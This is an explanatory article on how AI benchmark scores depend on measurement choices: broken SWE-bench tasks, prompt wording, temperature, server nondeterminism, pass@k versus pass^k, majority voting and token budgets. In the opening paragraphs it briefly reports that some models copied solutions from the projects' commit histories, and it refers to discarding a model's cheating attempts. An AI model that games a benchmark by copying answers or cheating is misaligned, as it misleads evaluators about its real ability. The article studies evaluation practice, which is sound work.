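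An evaluator can't correct a score by subtracting the roughly 30% of tasks that are broken, because overly strict tests lower the score and tests that miss part of the requested feature raise it. On 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the engineers chose lax tests as the fault more often than any other. A model that solved all 482 tasks the engineers did not class as broken, and no others, would score 66%, so the model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least 105 of the 249 broken ones. Some of those passes may be correct solutions, but others may come from lax tests or copying. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

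Deleting the faulty tasks also changes the quantity being measured, as discarding Sol's cheating attempts did. The best score on SWE-bench Verified at the time of the audit was 80.9%, or about 404 of the 500 tasks. If that model had failed all 82 faulty tasks, deleting them would raise its score to about 97%. That score would probably be too high, because OpenAI had audited only tasks that o3 often failed, and tests that accept wrong solutions are more likely to be among the 362 unaudited tasks.

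## Is the wording of the prompt part of what is measured?

Two evaluators can agree on the tasks and on what counts as success but still word the prompt differently. Evaluators using GPQA-Diamond, for example, all start with the same 198 questions and four possible answers to each, but each has to add instructions that tell the model what to do with them.

### The text around the question

The evaluator writes the instruction, which may ask the model to reason step by step, and decides how to order the answer options and whether to label them with letters or numbers. She may also include worked examples, which is called *few-shot* prompting. Many evaluators add a *system message*, a text that comes before the question and sets the model's general behaviour, such as "You are a helpful assistant." An *extraction rule* then finds the answer in the model's reply. A common rule searches the last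 line for the word "Answer" followed by a letter. If the model writes "so the correct option is C" instead, the rule finds nothing and the scorer marks the reply wrong even if C is correct.

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, showed that even changing a prompt's letter case, spacing or separators could shift scores considerably. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, found that rewording the instructions changed both the scores and the ranking of models. Both studies tested models that are now several generations old.

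### One benchmark in four libraries

Epoch AI compared the default settings with which four popular software libraries run GPQA-Diamond.

| Library | Instruction | System message | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| lm-evaluation-harness (EleutherAI) | Asks for the correct answer and prompts step-by-step thinking | None | 0 |
| simple-evals (OpenAI) | Asks for step-by-step thinking and a last line in a fixed format | Depends on the model | 0.5 |
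| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | Puts the question first, then asks for a letter | None | 1.0 |
| openbench (Groq) | Asks for a last line in a fixed format | "You are a helpful assistant." | 0.5 |

Epoch then ran gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, with different prompts and temperatures. Its average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a gap of about 12 questions. The gap can't be attributed to wording alone, because the settings also differed in temperature. It may not be due to either, because Epoch saw variation of the same size when it repeated a single implementation, and the differences were not statistically significant.

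To isolate the effect of the prompt, an evaluator would run every template many times at the same temperature. If single runs have a standard deviation of 2 points, the average of 16 runs, which is how many Epoch usually does on this benchmark, has a standard uncertainty of 0.5 points, and a 3-point effect of wording would be easy to see.

Epoch concludes that the prompt now usually makes little difference when reasoning models take simple benchmarks like GPQA-Diamond. Earlier results were sometimes harder to reconcile. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a claimed score of 65% on GPQA-Diamond, but Epoch measured 55% ± 3 points over 16 runs. Epoch attributed the gap to evaluation settings but could not determine which ones, partly because evaluators often don't report their prompt and temperature.

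### Scorers that miss correct answers

Some of the apparent sensitivity to prompts comes from the scoring method. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave seven models questions from six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates, and scored the results in two ways. The traditional method for multiple-choice questions was *log-likelihood scoring*, which compares the probabilities the model assigns to the options and takes the most probable one as its answer. The other let the model write a reply and had a second language model judge whether it matched the stored answer.

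On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the accuracy of Gemma-2, a small open model, ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates under log-likelihood scoring. The standard deviation was 28 points, compared with 0.5 points with the judge. The judge also made the ranking of four open models more stable, raising the average correlation between rankings under different templates from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means an identical order. A strict rule can do as well if its designers put enough work into it. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, a rule that recognised equivalent expressions was about as stable as the judge.

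Hua and colleagues conclude that templates have minimal impact on whether answers are correct. Their data support this for average scores but not for single questions. Human annotators checked Gemma-2's replies to 50 GPQA-Diamond questions under 12 templates. On 48% of the questions, the model answered correctly under some templates and incorrectly under others. Random sampling can't explain these changes, because the model always chose its most probable next token. The gains and losses must have largely cancelled out in the average.

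A judge also needs its own prompt. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared 50 judge prompts on six features of their wording, such as how the prompt addresses the judge. None of the six consistently raised agreement between the judge models, so evaluators have no recommended wording to adopt.

### Has the effect shrunk?

For strong models that reason before answering, changes to the instructions now seem to matter very little. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight reasoning models 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test under three prompts. One simply asked for the answer, one described an expert instructor and prescribed a method, and one demanded a single letter and nothing else. GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%, and Claude Opus 4 scored 97.9%, 98.0% and 97.8%. These models had almost no room to improve, which makes stability easier. But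 two much weaker models, which scored between 56% and 64%, showed no significant differences either. (One of them had gone from 53% to 70% on a separate test of 77 questions, and the larger set did not reproduce that jump.)

Ku left the questions themselves unchanged. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks in ways meant to preserve their meaning. The worst of three kinds of paraphrase lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 0.4 points and GPT-5's by 5.7. The worst of several word-level changes, such as typos and split words, lowered them by 6.5 and 9.3 points. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which may explain much of its loss, but reasoning helped Opus 4.5 only a little. Under three of the word-level changes, Opus 4.5 lost an average of 2.8 points without step-by-step reasoning and 2.4 points with it. A typical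 typo lowers scores less than the worst-case figures suggest.

Model rankings are less stable across prompt wordings when tasks are open-ended. *AlienBench* (2026) has models describe imaginary life on another planet and scores the structural novelty of the results. Across six wordings of the same request, the correlation between the model rankings from any two wordings ranged from 0.58 to 0.97, with a median of 0.75.

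The effect of wording looks largest when a problem counts as solved only if the model solves it under every wording. *The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models of modest size on 500 problems from each of three benchmarks, with about 20 rewordings per problem. Microsoft's Phi-4 solved 93.4% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K as originally worded, 99.2% under at least one wording, and only 38.2% under every wording.

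The 38.2% is consistent with a typical rewording lowering the score only slightly, because small losses compound, as with OSWorld's checkpoints: a 95.5% chance of success on each of 21 independent wordings gives only a 38% chance of success on all of them. The figure falls as the evaluator adds wordings, so it can't be interpreted without knowing how many were used. Thakur and colleagues also report that strong models lose more from rewording than they gain, and conclude that the best models' scores depend most on wording. Much of this is arithmetic, since a model that starts at 93.4% can gain at most 6.6 points but can lose up to 93.4.

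### One prompt, many prompts or the best prompt

Even a small effect of wording leaves the evaluator with a choice of measurand. Let a(x) be a model's accuracy with prompt x. Three quantities fit the description "the model's accuracy on these questions":

Fixed prompt: a(x₀)

Average: Σₓ P(x) a(x)

Best prompt: the largest a(x) for x in a set S

The first takes the least computation to measure, and other evaluators can reproduce it if they have the full text of x₀, including the system message and the extraction rule. But x₀, like a single harness, may happen to suit one model better than another, and testing more questions won't correct this.

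The average needs a distribution P, which sets the weight of each wording. Mizrahi and colleagues suggest averaging over a large collection of prompts for a developer who wants to know how robust a model is, and comparing each model with its own best prompt for someone choosing a model to build a product on, since the builder will tune the prompt anyway. Their advice is sensible, and the two methods can rank different models first. Thakur and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which optimising the prompts changed which model topped a leaderboard.

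An evaluator who reports a best-prompt score also has to specify the prompt set S and the search method. Luck inflates this score, just as it inflates the best score over several harnesses. If 12 prompts are equally good and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest will be about 3 points too high on average. An evaluator can avoid this error by choosing the prompt on one set of questions and reporting its score on another.

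### A measurement model with a term for wording

Jo and Wilson (2025), in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, set out the second quantity in detail. The paper is an earlier version of the position paper that called for evaluations to rest on a theory of capability. Their model of a score on question i is:

φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + εᵢ

Here φᵢ is the observed result, θᵢ is the model's true accuracy on the question, s(xᵢ) is the shift caused by the particular wording xᵢ, and εᵢ is random error with an average of zero. A fuller version adds terms for settings such as temperature. Conventional benchmarks leave out s, which would do little harm if the shifts were independent from question to question. Shifts with a standard deviation of 20 points would add a typical error of only 20/√200, or 1.4 points, to the average over 200 questions. Jo and Wilson argue that the shifts are not independent,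 because a benchmark's writers tend to word all its questions similarly. If that style adds 5 points to every question, the average is 5 points too high no matter how many questions there are.

With one wording per question, no amount of data can separate a model's true accuracy from the effect of the wording. A score of 65% could be a true accuracy of 60% with a wording that adds 5 points, or 70% with a wording that subtracts 5. Jo and Wilson assume that the wording's shift, s, averages zero over all the natural ways of wording a question, which makes θᵢ the average accuracy over those wordings. This assumption works as a definition of θᵢ rather than a claim about models, because θᵢ already includes any average shift.

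To estimate θ, an evaluator generates, for example, 20 wordings of each question, works out the share of correct replies for each question, and averages these shares. With 200 questions she has 4,000 replies, and at 65% the usual formula would give a standard uncertainty of 0.75 points. But that formula assumes the replies are independent, and a model that fails a question under one wording will often fail it under the others. Jo and Wilson instead use a *clustered bootstrap*, which draws 200 questions at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, keeps each question's 20 replies together, and recalculates the average. The spread of the averages over many such draws gives the uncertainty, which would be about 2.8 points for the imaginary model of the previous section.

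Jo and Wilson tested seven small open models on eight tasks, such as choosing which of two words rhymes with a third. In 38 of the 56 model-task combinations, the original wording gave a systematically different score from the average over 20 rewordings, by as much as 15 points in either direction. The direction had no clear pattern; the original wording of the rhyming task, for instance, lowered the score of one Llama model and raised that of a Qwen model. On a task about causes, a smaller Qwen model beat a larger one with the original wording but lost to it on average across the rewordings. With GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, the shift on a film recommendation task was at most 8 points. The rewordings also changed the order of any answer options, so these shifts reflect the whole presentation, not just the phrasing.

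They also report that results for a single question varied across rewordings by 10 to 50 points for the small models and 0 to 30 for the two GPT models. These figures are harder to interpret because the small models answered each rewording only once, at a temperature of 0.9. A model that got a question right half the time under one unchanging prompt would also show a variation of 50 points.

An average over wordings depends on who writes them. Jo and Wilson used wordings that language models and people wrote and people checked, and for GPQA they used GPT-4.1 mini. Romanou and colleagues used GPT-4o, and they note that a language model's paraphrases may be easier than people's because they standardise the language. When Thakur and colleagues used other language models to write, check and judge their rewordings, the share of problems on which at least one rewording turned a correct answer into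 a wrong one fell from 46% to between 34% and 36%. In the later version of their paper, Jo and Wilson show that an average over generated wordings converges to the true accuracy plus the generator's bias. They call the truth unknowable and present rewording as a test of whether conclusions are stable. An evaluator who names the generator and publishes its wordings has at least defined a quantity that others can measure.

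### Is coping with rewording part of the ability?

Jo and Wilson treat the effect of wording as an error to average away. But someone who understands a problem about the thickness of four books can solve it however it is worded. If a model can't, one could say that it has less of the ability and that this doesn't show in the average.

Imagine two models that both average 80% over many wordings. Model A answers the same 80% of the questions correctly under every wording, while model B answers every question correctly under 80% of the wordings. Romanou and colleagues separate such cases by splitting the variance of the results, with 1 for a correct reply and 0 for a wrong one:

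Var(Y) = V_item + V_prompt

V_item is the variance between questions, and V_prompt is the average variance between wordings of the same question. Models A and B both have a total variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, but it is all V_item for A and all V_prompt for B. In their experiments, V_prompt was more than a quarter of the total for the two commercial models and about half for most of the open models. They ran each prompt only once, so they describe their V_prompt figures as upper limits, because the figures also include the randomness of sampling.

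A customer who asks one question in her own words has an 80% chance of a correct answer from either model. If she can recognise a wrong answer and ask again in other words, B is much better. If she needs to know in advance which kinds of question are safe to ask, A is better. The objection is right that the average leaves out something people need, but replacing it with the worst case would rate B close to zero. The remedy is to report the variation next to the average, as Jo and Wilson also recommend.

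The objection is weaker for wordings that no user would write and for the evaluator's own formatting. A model that names the right option but omits the word "Answer" has failed at following instructions, which is a different ability from knowing chemistry. Format can strongly influence what a benchmark measures. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared the scores of 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found cases where benchmarks with the same task structure or score format correlated more strongly than benchmarks for the same concept.

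Knowing who writes each part of the prompt helps an evaluator decide what the definition should fix. The developer of a company's chatbot writes the system message once, but customers word their questions in many different ways. An evaluator would therefore hold the system message fixed, average over wordings like those customers use, including typos, and use a scorer that accepts any correct reply.

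## How do sampling and the rule for combining answers define a score?

A model can give different replies to the same prompt because the software draws each token at random. An evaluator who has settled on the tasks, the harness and the wording still has to choose how random to make the draw and a rule for combining several replies, some right and some wrong, into one score.

### What temperature does

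The formula in the first section makes a token's probability proportional to exp(z / T), where z is the number the model computes for that token and T is the temperature. Suppose a model's next token will name the wettest month and there are only three possible tokens: "August" with a z of 2, "July" with 1 and "October" with 0. The table gives their probabilities in per cent.

| Temperature | August | July | October |
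|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.7 | 11.7 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 66.5 | 24.5 | 9.0 |
| 2 | 50.6 | 30.7 | 18.6 |

A higher temperature brings the tokens' probabilities closer together without changing their ranking. At a temperature of 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the token with the highest z, a method called *greedy decoding*.

Small probabilities matter because replies are long. If each step has a 0.1% chance of drawing a token that ruins the reply, a reply of 1,000 tokens has only a 37% chance of surviving. If the chance is 0.01%, the reply survives 90% of the time. (Models sometimes recover from an odd token, so the real losses are smaller.)

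### A success probability for every task

With everything else fixed, the probability p that the model answers a given task correctly depends on the temperature. Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, measured this dependence for four small open models on questions about programming, mathematics and what characters in stories believe. They typically drew 1,500 replies to each question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures between 0.075 and 4.2.

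For nearly all the questions, p either started at 1 and fell as the temperature rose from 0, or started at 0, climbed to a single peak and then fell. The lowest temperature tested was 0.075, so the values of p at a temperature of 0 are inferred, not counted from replies. At that temperature, a model without any outside source of randomness gives the same reply every time, so p is either 0 or 1.

Scores at temperature 0 and 0.7 therefore measure different quantities. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 90% of its replies at 0.7, but greedy decoding gives a wrong answer. The question contributes 0.9 to the expected score at 0.7 and nothing to the score at 0. An evaluator who chooses 0 to eliminate scatter gets more consistent scores but changes the quantity being measured, like an engineer who always measures a sheet's thickness at its centre.

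### How much temperature changes scores

Some evaluators set temperature to 0 partly because Renze and Guven reported in 2024 that temperature had no statistically significant effect on problem solving. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) cites this finding as one reason for its choice. In more recent results, the effect depends on the model and the range of temperatures.

In *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, La Rosa (2026) ran 13 open models at temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, six models lost 17 to 38 points from 0.7 to 1.3, while the other seven lost at most 10. The losses came from replies that ran to the token limit or never stated an answer. Samplers that discard the least probable tokens before each draw mainly helped the models that high temperatures had damaged.

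Most deployed systems have default temperatures between 0.6 and 1.0, according to La Rosa, so 1.3 is higher than most users would encounter. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) compared temperatures of 0 and 1 for four open models on 1,094 questions. The share of complete answers changed by less than half a point for every model, and the models' ranking stayed the same.

Even in that range, a model that is close to failing can be sensitive to temperature. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested a version of Qwen3-32B compressed to about two bits per parameter to save memory. The compressed model scored 60.6% with greedy decoding and 65.0% at a temperature of 0.6, partly because it got stuck repeating itself less often at 0.6. A smaller model compressed the same way scored 16% to 17% under both settings. An evaluator can't tell whether her model is sensitive to temperature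 without trying more than one.

With some commercial models, an evaluator can no longer choose the temperature. *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, includes an error message that rejects a temperature of 0.2 and accepts only the default of 1. The documentation of OpenRouter (2026), a service that passes requests on to models from many developers, states that Claude Opus 4.7 no longer supports the temperature setting and that the service will ignore it. An evaluator who sets the temperature to 0 in her script could therefore publish a setting the model never used.

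### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee identical replies

Greedy decoding involves no random draw, but the same prompt can get different replies because of rounding. Computers store a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. With three significant digits, 1000 + 4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 gives 1000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010.

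Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) attributes differences between runs of the same prompt to changes in how many requests the server processes together, in a *batch*. The batch size varies with how busy the server is, and it affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. A change in batch size can therefore shift the z values slightly, and if the top two tokens are nearly tied, the second can overtake the first. The text may be quite different from that point on. Many engineers instead blame the parallel processors that run models, on the theory that whichever part finishes first gets added first. The paper rejects this explanation because the chips give identical results whenever the server handles exactly the same set of requests.

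Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model gave 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as the physicist's birthplace and 8 with "New York City".

Both birthplaces are correct, and the experiment counted distinct texts, not wrong answers, so it doesn't estimate the effect on a benchmark score. It does show that evaluators can't assume p is exactly 0 or 1 at temperature 0 on an ordinary server. Server load is an influence quantity that an evaluator using a company's service can't see or hold constant.

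Engineers can remove the effect by making the order of additions independent of the batch size. When Thinking Machines Lab did this, all 1,000 replies were the same. In a speed test with a smaller model, the fix increased the time for 1,000 short replies from 26 to 42 seconds. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that a later version of the fix slowed the server by about 34% on average. This version also let users set a *seed*, a number that fixes the random draws, so that replies are repeatable even above temperature 0.

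Repeatable replies help people check each other's work, but repeating them adds no information about p. Running a task five times with the same seed gives five copies of one reply, so their agreement is no evidence that a different seed would give the same result.

### Rules for combining replies

Suppose an evaluator runs a task several times, and each run is independently correct with probability p. Five rules for combining the answers are common.

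| Rule | What has to be correct | Probability for one task |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over runs | A single run, on average | p |
| pass@k | At least one of k runs | 1 − (1 − p)^k |
| pass^k | All k runs | p^k |
| Majority vote | The most common of k answers | Depends on p and on the wrong answers |
| Best of n | The answer that a separate judge picks from n | From p to 1 − (1 − p)^n |

Under each rule, the benchmark score is the average over the tasks. The formula for pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, because (1 − p)^k is the chance that all k runs fail. Programming benchmarks made pass@k popular. *τ-bench* (Yao et al., 2024), a benchmark of customer-service conversations, introduced pass^k because companies need such systems to be consistent. The best-of-n score depends on the judge, and ranges from the score with a judge that picks at random to the score with one that always spots a correct answer.

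The score from a majority vote depends on how the wrong answers are distributed. Suppose a system gets a task right 40% of the time, and we score the most common of five answers. If the system always gives the same wrong answer, the right one needs three votes and wins 32% of the time, so voting lowers the score. If its wrong answers are all different, the right one needs only two votes and wins 66% of the time (counting ties as failures), so voting raises the score.

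Suppose a benchmark has two tasks. System A solves each with probability 0.5, while system B always solves one and never solves the other.

| Rule | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over runs | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| pass@5 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| pass^5 | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| Majority of five, same wrong answer every time | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Majority of five, wrong answers all different | 0.81 | 0.50 |

A report that gives only the mean would make the two systems look equal. A scores nearly twice as high as B under pass@5 but close to zero under pass^5. B scores 0.50 on all three measures because its outcome on each task is the same in every run.

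The example also shows that a benchmark's average score is not enough to calculate pass@5. Putting B's average of 0.5 into 1 − (1 − p)^5 gives 0.97, almost double the correct figure. The formula applies to each task separately, before the evaluator averages the results.

Real systems lie between A and B. In the τ-bench results that *Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites, OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded in 61% of single attempts at retail tasks but completed only 25% of the tasks in all eight attempts. If every task had been equally hard for it, the second figure would have been 0.61⁸, or about 2%. GPT-4o must therefore have handled some of the tasks very reliably and others poorly. (*Beyond pass@1* prints the 25% as "pass@8", which can't be right under the usual definition, because eight chances are never worse than one.)

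### How k and temperature interact

The number k also determines which tasks affect the score. At k = 1, a task with p = 0.5 adds half a point and one with p = 0.01 adds almost nothing. At k = 100, the system is practically certain to solve the easier task and has a 63% chance of solving the harder one. Orly and colleagues showed that the tasks most sensitive to additional runs are those that take about k attempts to solve. By their formulas, at k = 100 these are mostly tasks that a system solves between 0.2% and 3% of the time.

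The best temperature can therefore change with k. Suppose a model has success probabilities of 0.9 and 0 on two tasks at a low temperature, and 0.6 and 0.2 at a high one. The low temperature has the higher mean, 0.45 against 0.40. But the high temperature has the higher pass@10, 0.95 against 0.50, because ten attempts are usually enough to solve a task with a success probability of 0.2.

In the data of Orly and colleagues, no single temperature was best for every k. The best possible mixture of temperatures beat each fixed temperature by about 10% for at least some values of k. Most of that advantage disappeared when they chose a separate temperature for each k. Comparing two models at pass@100 with a temperature chosen for single answers may therefore put one of them at a disadvantage, so the description of the comparison needs to include both k and the temperature.

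### Estimating pass@k from a limited number of runs

An evaluator doesn't know p, so she runs a task n times and counts c correct replies. If she uses c/n for p and calculates 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, the result is too low on average.

This happens because (1 − p)^k is a curve that bends upwards. When c/n is too low, the calculated chance of total failure rises by more than it falls when c/n is too high by the same amount. The errors in c/n average out over many repetitions, but the calculated chance of total failure is still too high on average. For system A, with five runs of a task and k = 5, the calculated chance of at least one success averages 0.89, while the true value is 0.97.

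Chen and colleagues gave an unbiased alternative in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021):

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs that are all wrong. The fraction is therefore the chance that k different runs picked from the n include no correct reply. With 3 correct replies in 10 runs and k = 5, the fraction is 21/252, so the estimate is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. The simpler calculation gives 0.83 because it allows the same run to be picked more than once, so a repeated failure can take the place of a correct run.

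The corresponding estimate for pass^k is C(c, k) / C(n, k), the chance that k runs picked in this way are all correct. Here the shortcut (c/n)^k overstates a system's reliability. With 3 correct replies in 10 and k = 2, it gives 0.09 instead of 0.07.

Both estimates need at least k runs, but n can be larger. *PythonSaga* (2024) notes that n varies widely in practice. The developers of the StarCoder model, for example, used 200 runs per problem for open models and 20 for models available only through a company's servers. With the unbiased formula, the estimates for both groups measure the same quantity, but those from 20 runs are less certain.

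### Which rules describe something a user could run?

The mean score over repeated samples measures how well a system does when a user asks each question once. A user can also ask 64 times and take the most common answer, or have another model choose among the replies. Both methods cost more to run, but neither requires knowing the right answer in advance, so each is a usable system with its own score.

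Pass@k is different because it gives credit if any of k answers is right, without requiring anyone to pick out the right one. The evaluator can give this credit only because she has the answer key. A user who gets five different totals for August's rainfall has no such key, so the system has not solved her problem. Pass@k therefore describes a usable system only if the user has an independent way to check the answers. She may have one in programming, where she can run tests, or in mathematics, where software can verify a formal proof. A related choice is whether a benchmark should let a system submit repeatedly until its token budget runs out.

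OpenAI's results from a programming contest show how much scores can differ under these rules. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), a model trained from o1, the company's first reasoning model, competed in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. It generated many programs for each problem and could submit 50 of them. The model scored 213 points when a procedure chose the 50 using public tests, tests the model wrote itself and a learned scoring function. Choosing at random would have scored 156 on average. With 10,000 submissions allowed and no selection, the model scored 362. That score relies on the contest's grading to pick out the successful programs, as pass@k relies on the answer key to pick out correct answers.

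Pass^k doesn't produce an answer, so nobody could "run" it either, but it describes something users experience. A company whose chatbot handles the same kind of refund every day cares whether the chatbot gets all of them right. *AssetOpsBench* (2025), a benchmark of maintenance work on industrial equipment, adopts pass^k because industrial users need consistent behaviour and often can't retry. However, it reports k = 1 by default, which is the mean and so can't distinguish system A from system B.

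Papers describe these quantities differently. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) calls the mean a measure of capability and success in all runs a measure of reliability. *Claw-Eval* (2026) treats pass@k and pass^k as upper and lower bounds on performance. That description is fair, but the bounds move apart as k grows. For system A they are 0.75 and 0.25 at k = 2 and 0.97 and 0.03 at k = 5, while the true mean stays at 0.50. *Claw-Eval* also gives each run a graded score and counts the run as a pass if the score is above 0.75. Its ranking of models by pass^3 changed little at nearby thresholds but noticeably more at 0.90, so on such benchmarks the threshold is also part of the rule.

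### When laboratories compare single answers with votes

Google's report on its first Gemini models, *Gemini* (2023), compared them with GPT-4 on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. When the prompt contained five worked examples, GPT-4 led Gemini Ultra by 86.4% to 83.7%. When each model answered each question 32 times with step-by-step reasoning and the evaluators combined the answers into one, Ultra led by 90.0% to 87.3%. The reversal can't be attributed to the combining rule alone, because the prompt changed too. *An In-depth Look at Gemini's Language Abilities* (2023), an independent evaluation, decided against sampling several answers, describing it as much more expensive and not always feasible.

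In *Learning to reason with LLMs*, OpenAI reported scores for single answers alongside scores for votes over several answers. The tests included GPQA-Diamond and the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition with 15 problems.

| Percentage correct | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, one answer | 9.3 | 44.6 | 74.4 |
| AIME, vote of 64 | 13.4 | 56.7 | 83.3 |
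| GPQA-Diamond, one answer | 50.6 | 73.3 | 77.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond, vote of 64 | 56.1 | 78.3 | 78.0 |

Voting raised o1's score by 9 points on AIME but by less than a point on GPQA-Diamond. On GPQA-Diamond, o1 leads o1-preview by 4 points with single answers but trails it by 0.3 points with voting, which is effectively a tie. On AIME, OpenAI also had a learned scoring function choose among 1,000 answers, which raised o1's score to 93%. o1 therefore has three AIME scores, 74%, 83% and 93%, each from a system that someone with enough money could run.

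The best-known dispute followed in February 2025, when xAI released Grok 3. xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) reports a score of 93.3% on that year's AIME, labeled "cons@64", meaning that each answer was chosen by a vote among 64 attempts. Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* lists the scores that people were comparing.

| AIME 2025, percentage correct | One answer | Vote of 64 |
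|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 77.3 | 93.3 |
| Grok 3 mini | 82 | 90.8 |
| OpenAI's o3-mini (high effort) | 86.6 | Not in xAI's chart |

According to Tech Edition (2025), OpenAI employees objected that xAI's chart left out the vote score for o3-mini. With single answers, o3-mini beat both Grok models, but readers could not tell from the chart whether it would also have done so with votes. A vote over 64 answers is a legitimate measurand, and xAI named it in its text. Its mistake was to compare that score with another company's single-answer score.

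The rule also changes which of xAI's two models scores higher in tests xAI ran itself. Grok 3 mini is 4.7 points ahead with single answers and 2.5 points behind with votes. One AIME problem is worth 6.7 points, so neither lead is large enough to establish which model is better.

### More runs or a clearer rule

"We ran each task 64 times" can mean that the evaluators averaged 64 single answers to get a more precise mean, or that they took a vote among 64 answers to produce one result. Vals AI, a company that tests models, ran each model eight times on each AIME exam and averaged the single-answer scores, because an exam with so few problems gives noisy results. In that case n was 8 and k was 1. For Grok 3's score of 93.3%, k was 64.

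Running each task more times reduces the uncertainty of a score without changing what the score means. Suppose a benchmark has 200 tasks and system A solves each with probability 0.5. Its expected mean score is 50%, with a standard uncertainty of 1.6 points at five runs per task and 0.16 points at 500. At either number of runs, its expected pass@5 is 97% and its expected pass^5 is 3%. A reader who knows only that the evaluator ran each task 500 times can't tell which of the three figures to expect unless the description also gives the rule for combining runs, such as "mean over runs".

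*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) criticizes related work for often reporting only the mean, too often basing it on a single run, and too rarely stating the number of runs.

More runs also average out only what varies from run to run. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) analyses runs that share a hidden condition, such as whether a website is working. Suppose a system succeeds 90% of the time when the site works and 10% when it doesn't, and each state is equally likely. Its mean is 0.5, like system A's. If all five runs take place on the same day, pass^5 is 0.30 instead of the 0.03 expected from independent runs, and pass@5 is 0.70 instead of 0.97. Comparing the observed pass^k with p^k for each task therefore helps check whether the runs were independent. If they were not, 500 runs in one afternoon could give a very precise estimate of the system's performance when the site is broken,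 rather than of its overall mean.

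## How much computing, which tools and which servers does a score assume?

An evaluator who runs a task 500 times with the same token budget still can't tell how the system would perform with a larger one. The evaluator also has to decide which tools the model may use, how much memory the machine running those tools has, and whose servers run the model. Any of these choices can change a score even if the model, the tasks and the rule for combining answers stay the same.

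### Seven benchmarks with larger budgets

In June 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, published a large study of token budgets, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026). The study covers three successive models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks: Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work), SWE-Bench Pro (software repair), FrontierMath (hard mathematics problems), Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields) and HealthBench (medical conversations that a judge model grades with physicians' rubrics). It also includes earlier AISI results, partly from other models, on 71 short hacking challenges and on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network.

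Each model attempted each task five times under each condition, always with the same simple harness. The budgets were 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt on the main benchmarks and up to 100 million on the hacking tasks. They are large partly because they include the tokens the model rereads from the conversation at every step. For example, fifty steps with an average conversation of 100,000 tokens use 5 million.

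A model can take in only so much text at once, and the smallest limit among the models in this study was 200,000 tokens. The harness used *context compaction* to let long attempts continue. When the conversation passed 130,000 tokens, the harness replaced the earlier turns with a summary written by the model.

The harness also let a model submit up to 999 answers in one attempt. After each answer, it prompted the model to refine the answer or try a different approach. The attempt ended if a judge model classified three or more answers in a row as having the same meaning. In one condition, the harness reported only that it had saved the answer. In the other, it reported whether the answer was correct (or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned), and the attempt ended at the first fully correct answer.

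The table shows the average gain, in percentage points, when the budget rises from the top of the usual range to the study's limit, with both conditions pooled. The last column, calculated from the others, shows the gain per tenfold increase in tokens.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Study's budget | Gain | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
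| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 86 | 0.9 to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 0.5 to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
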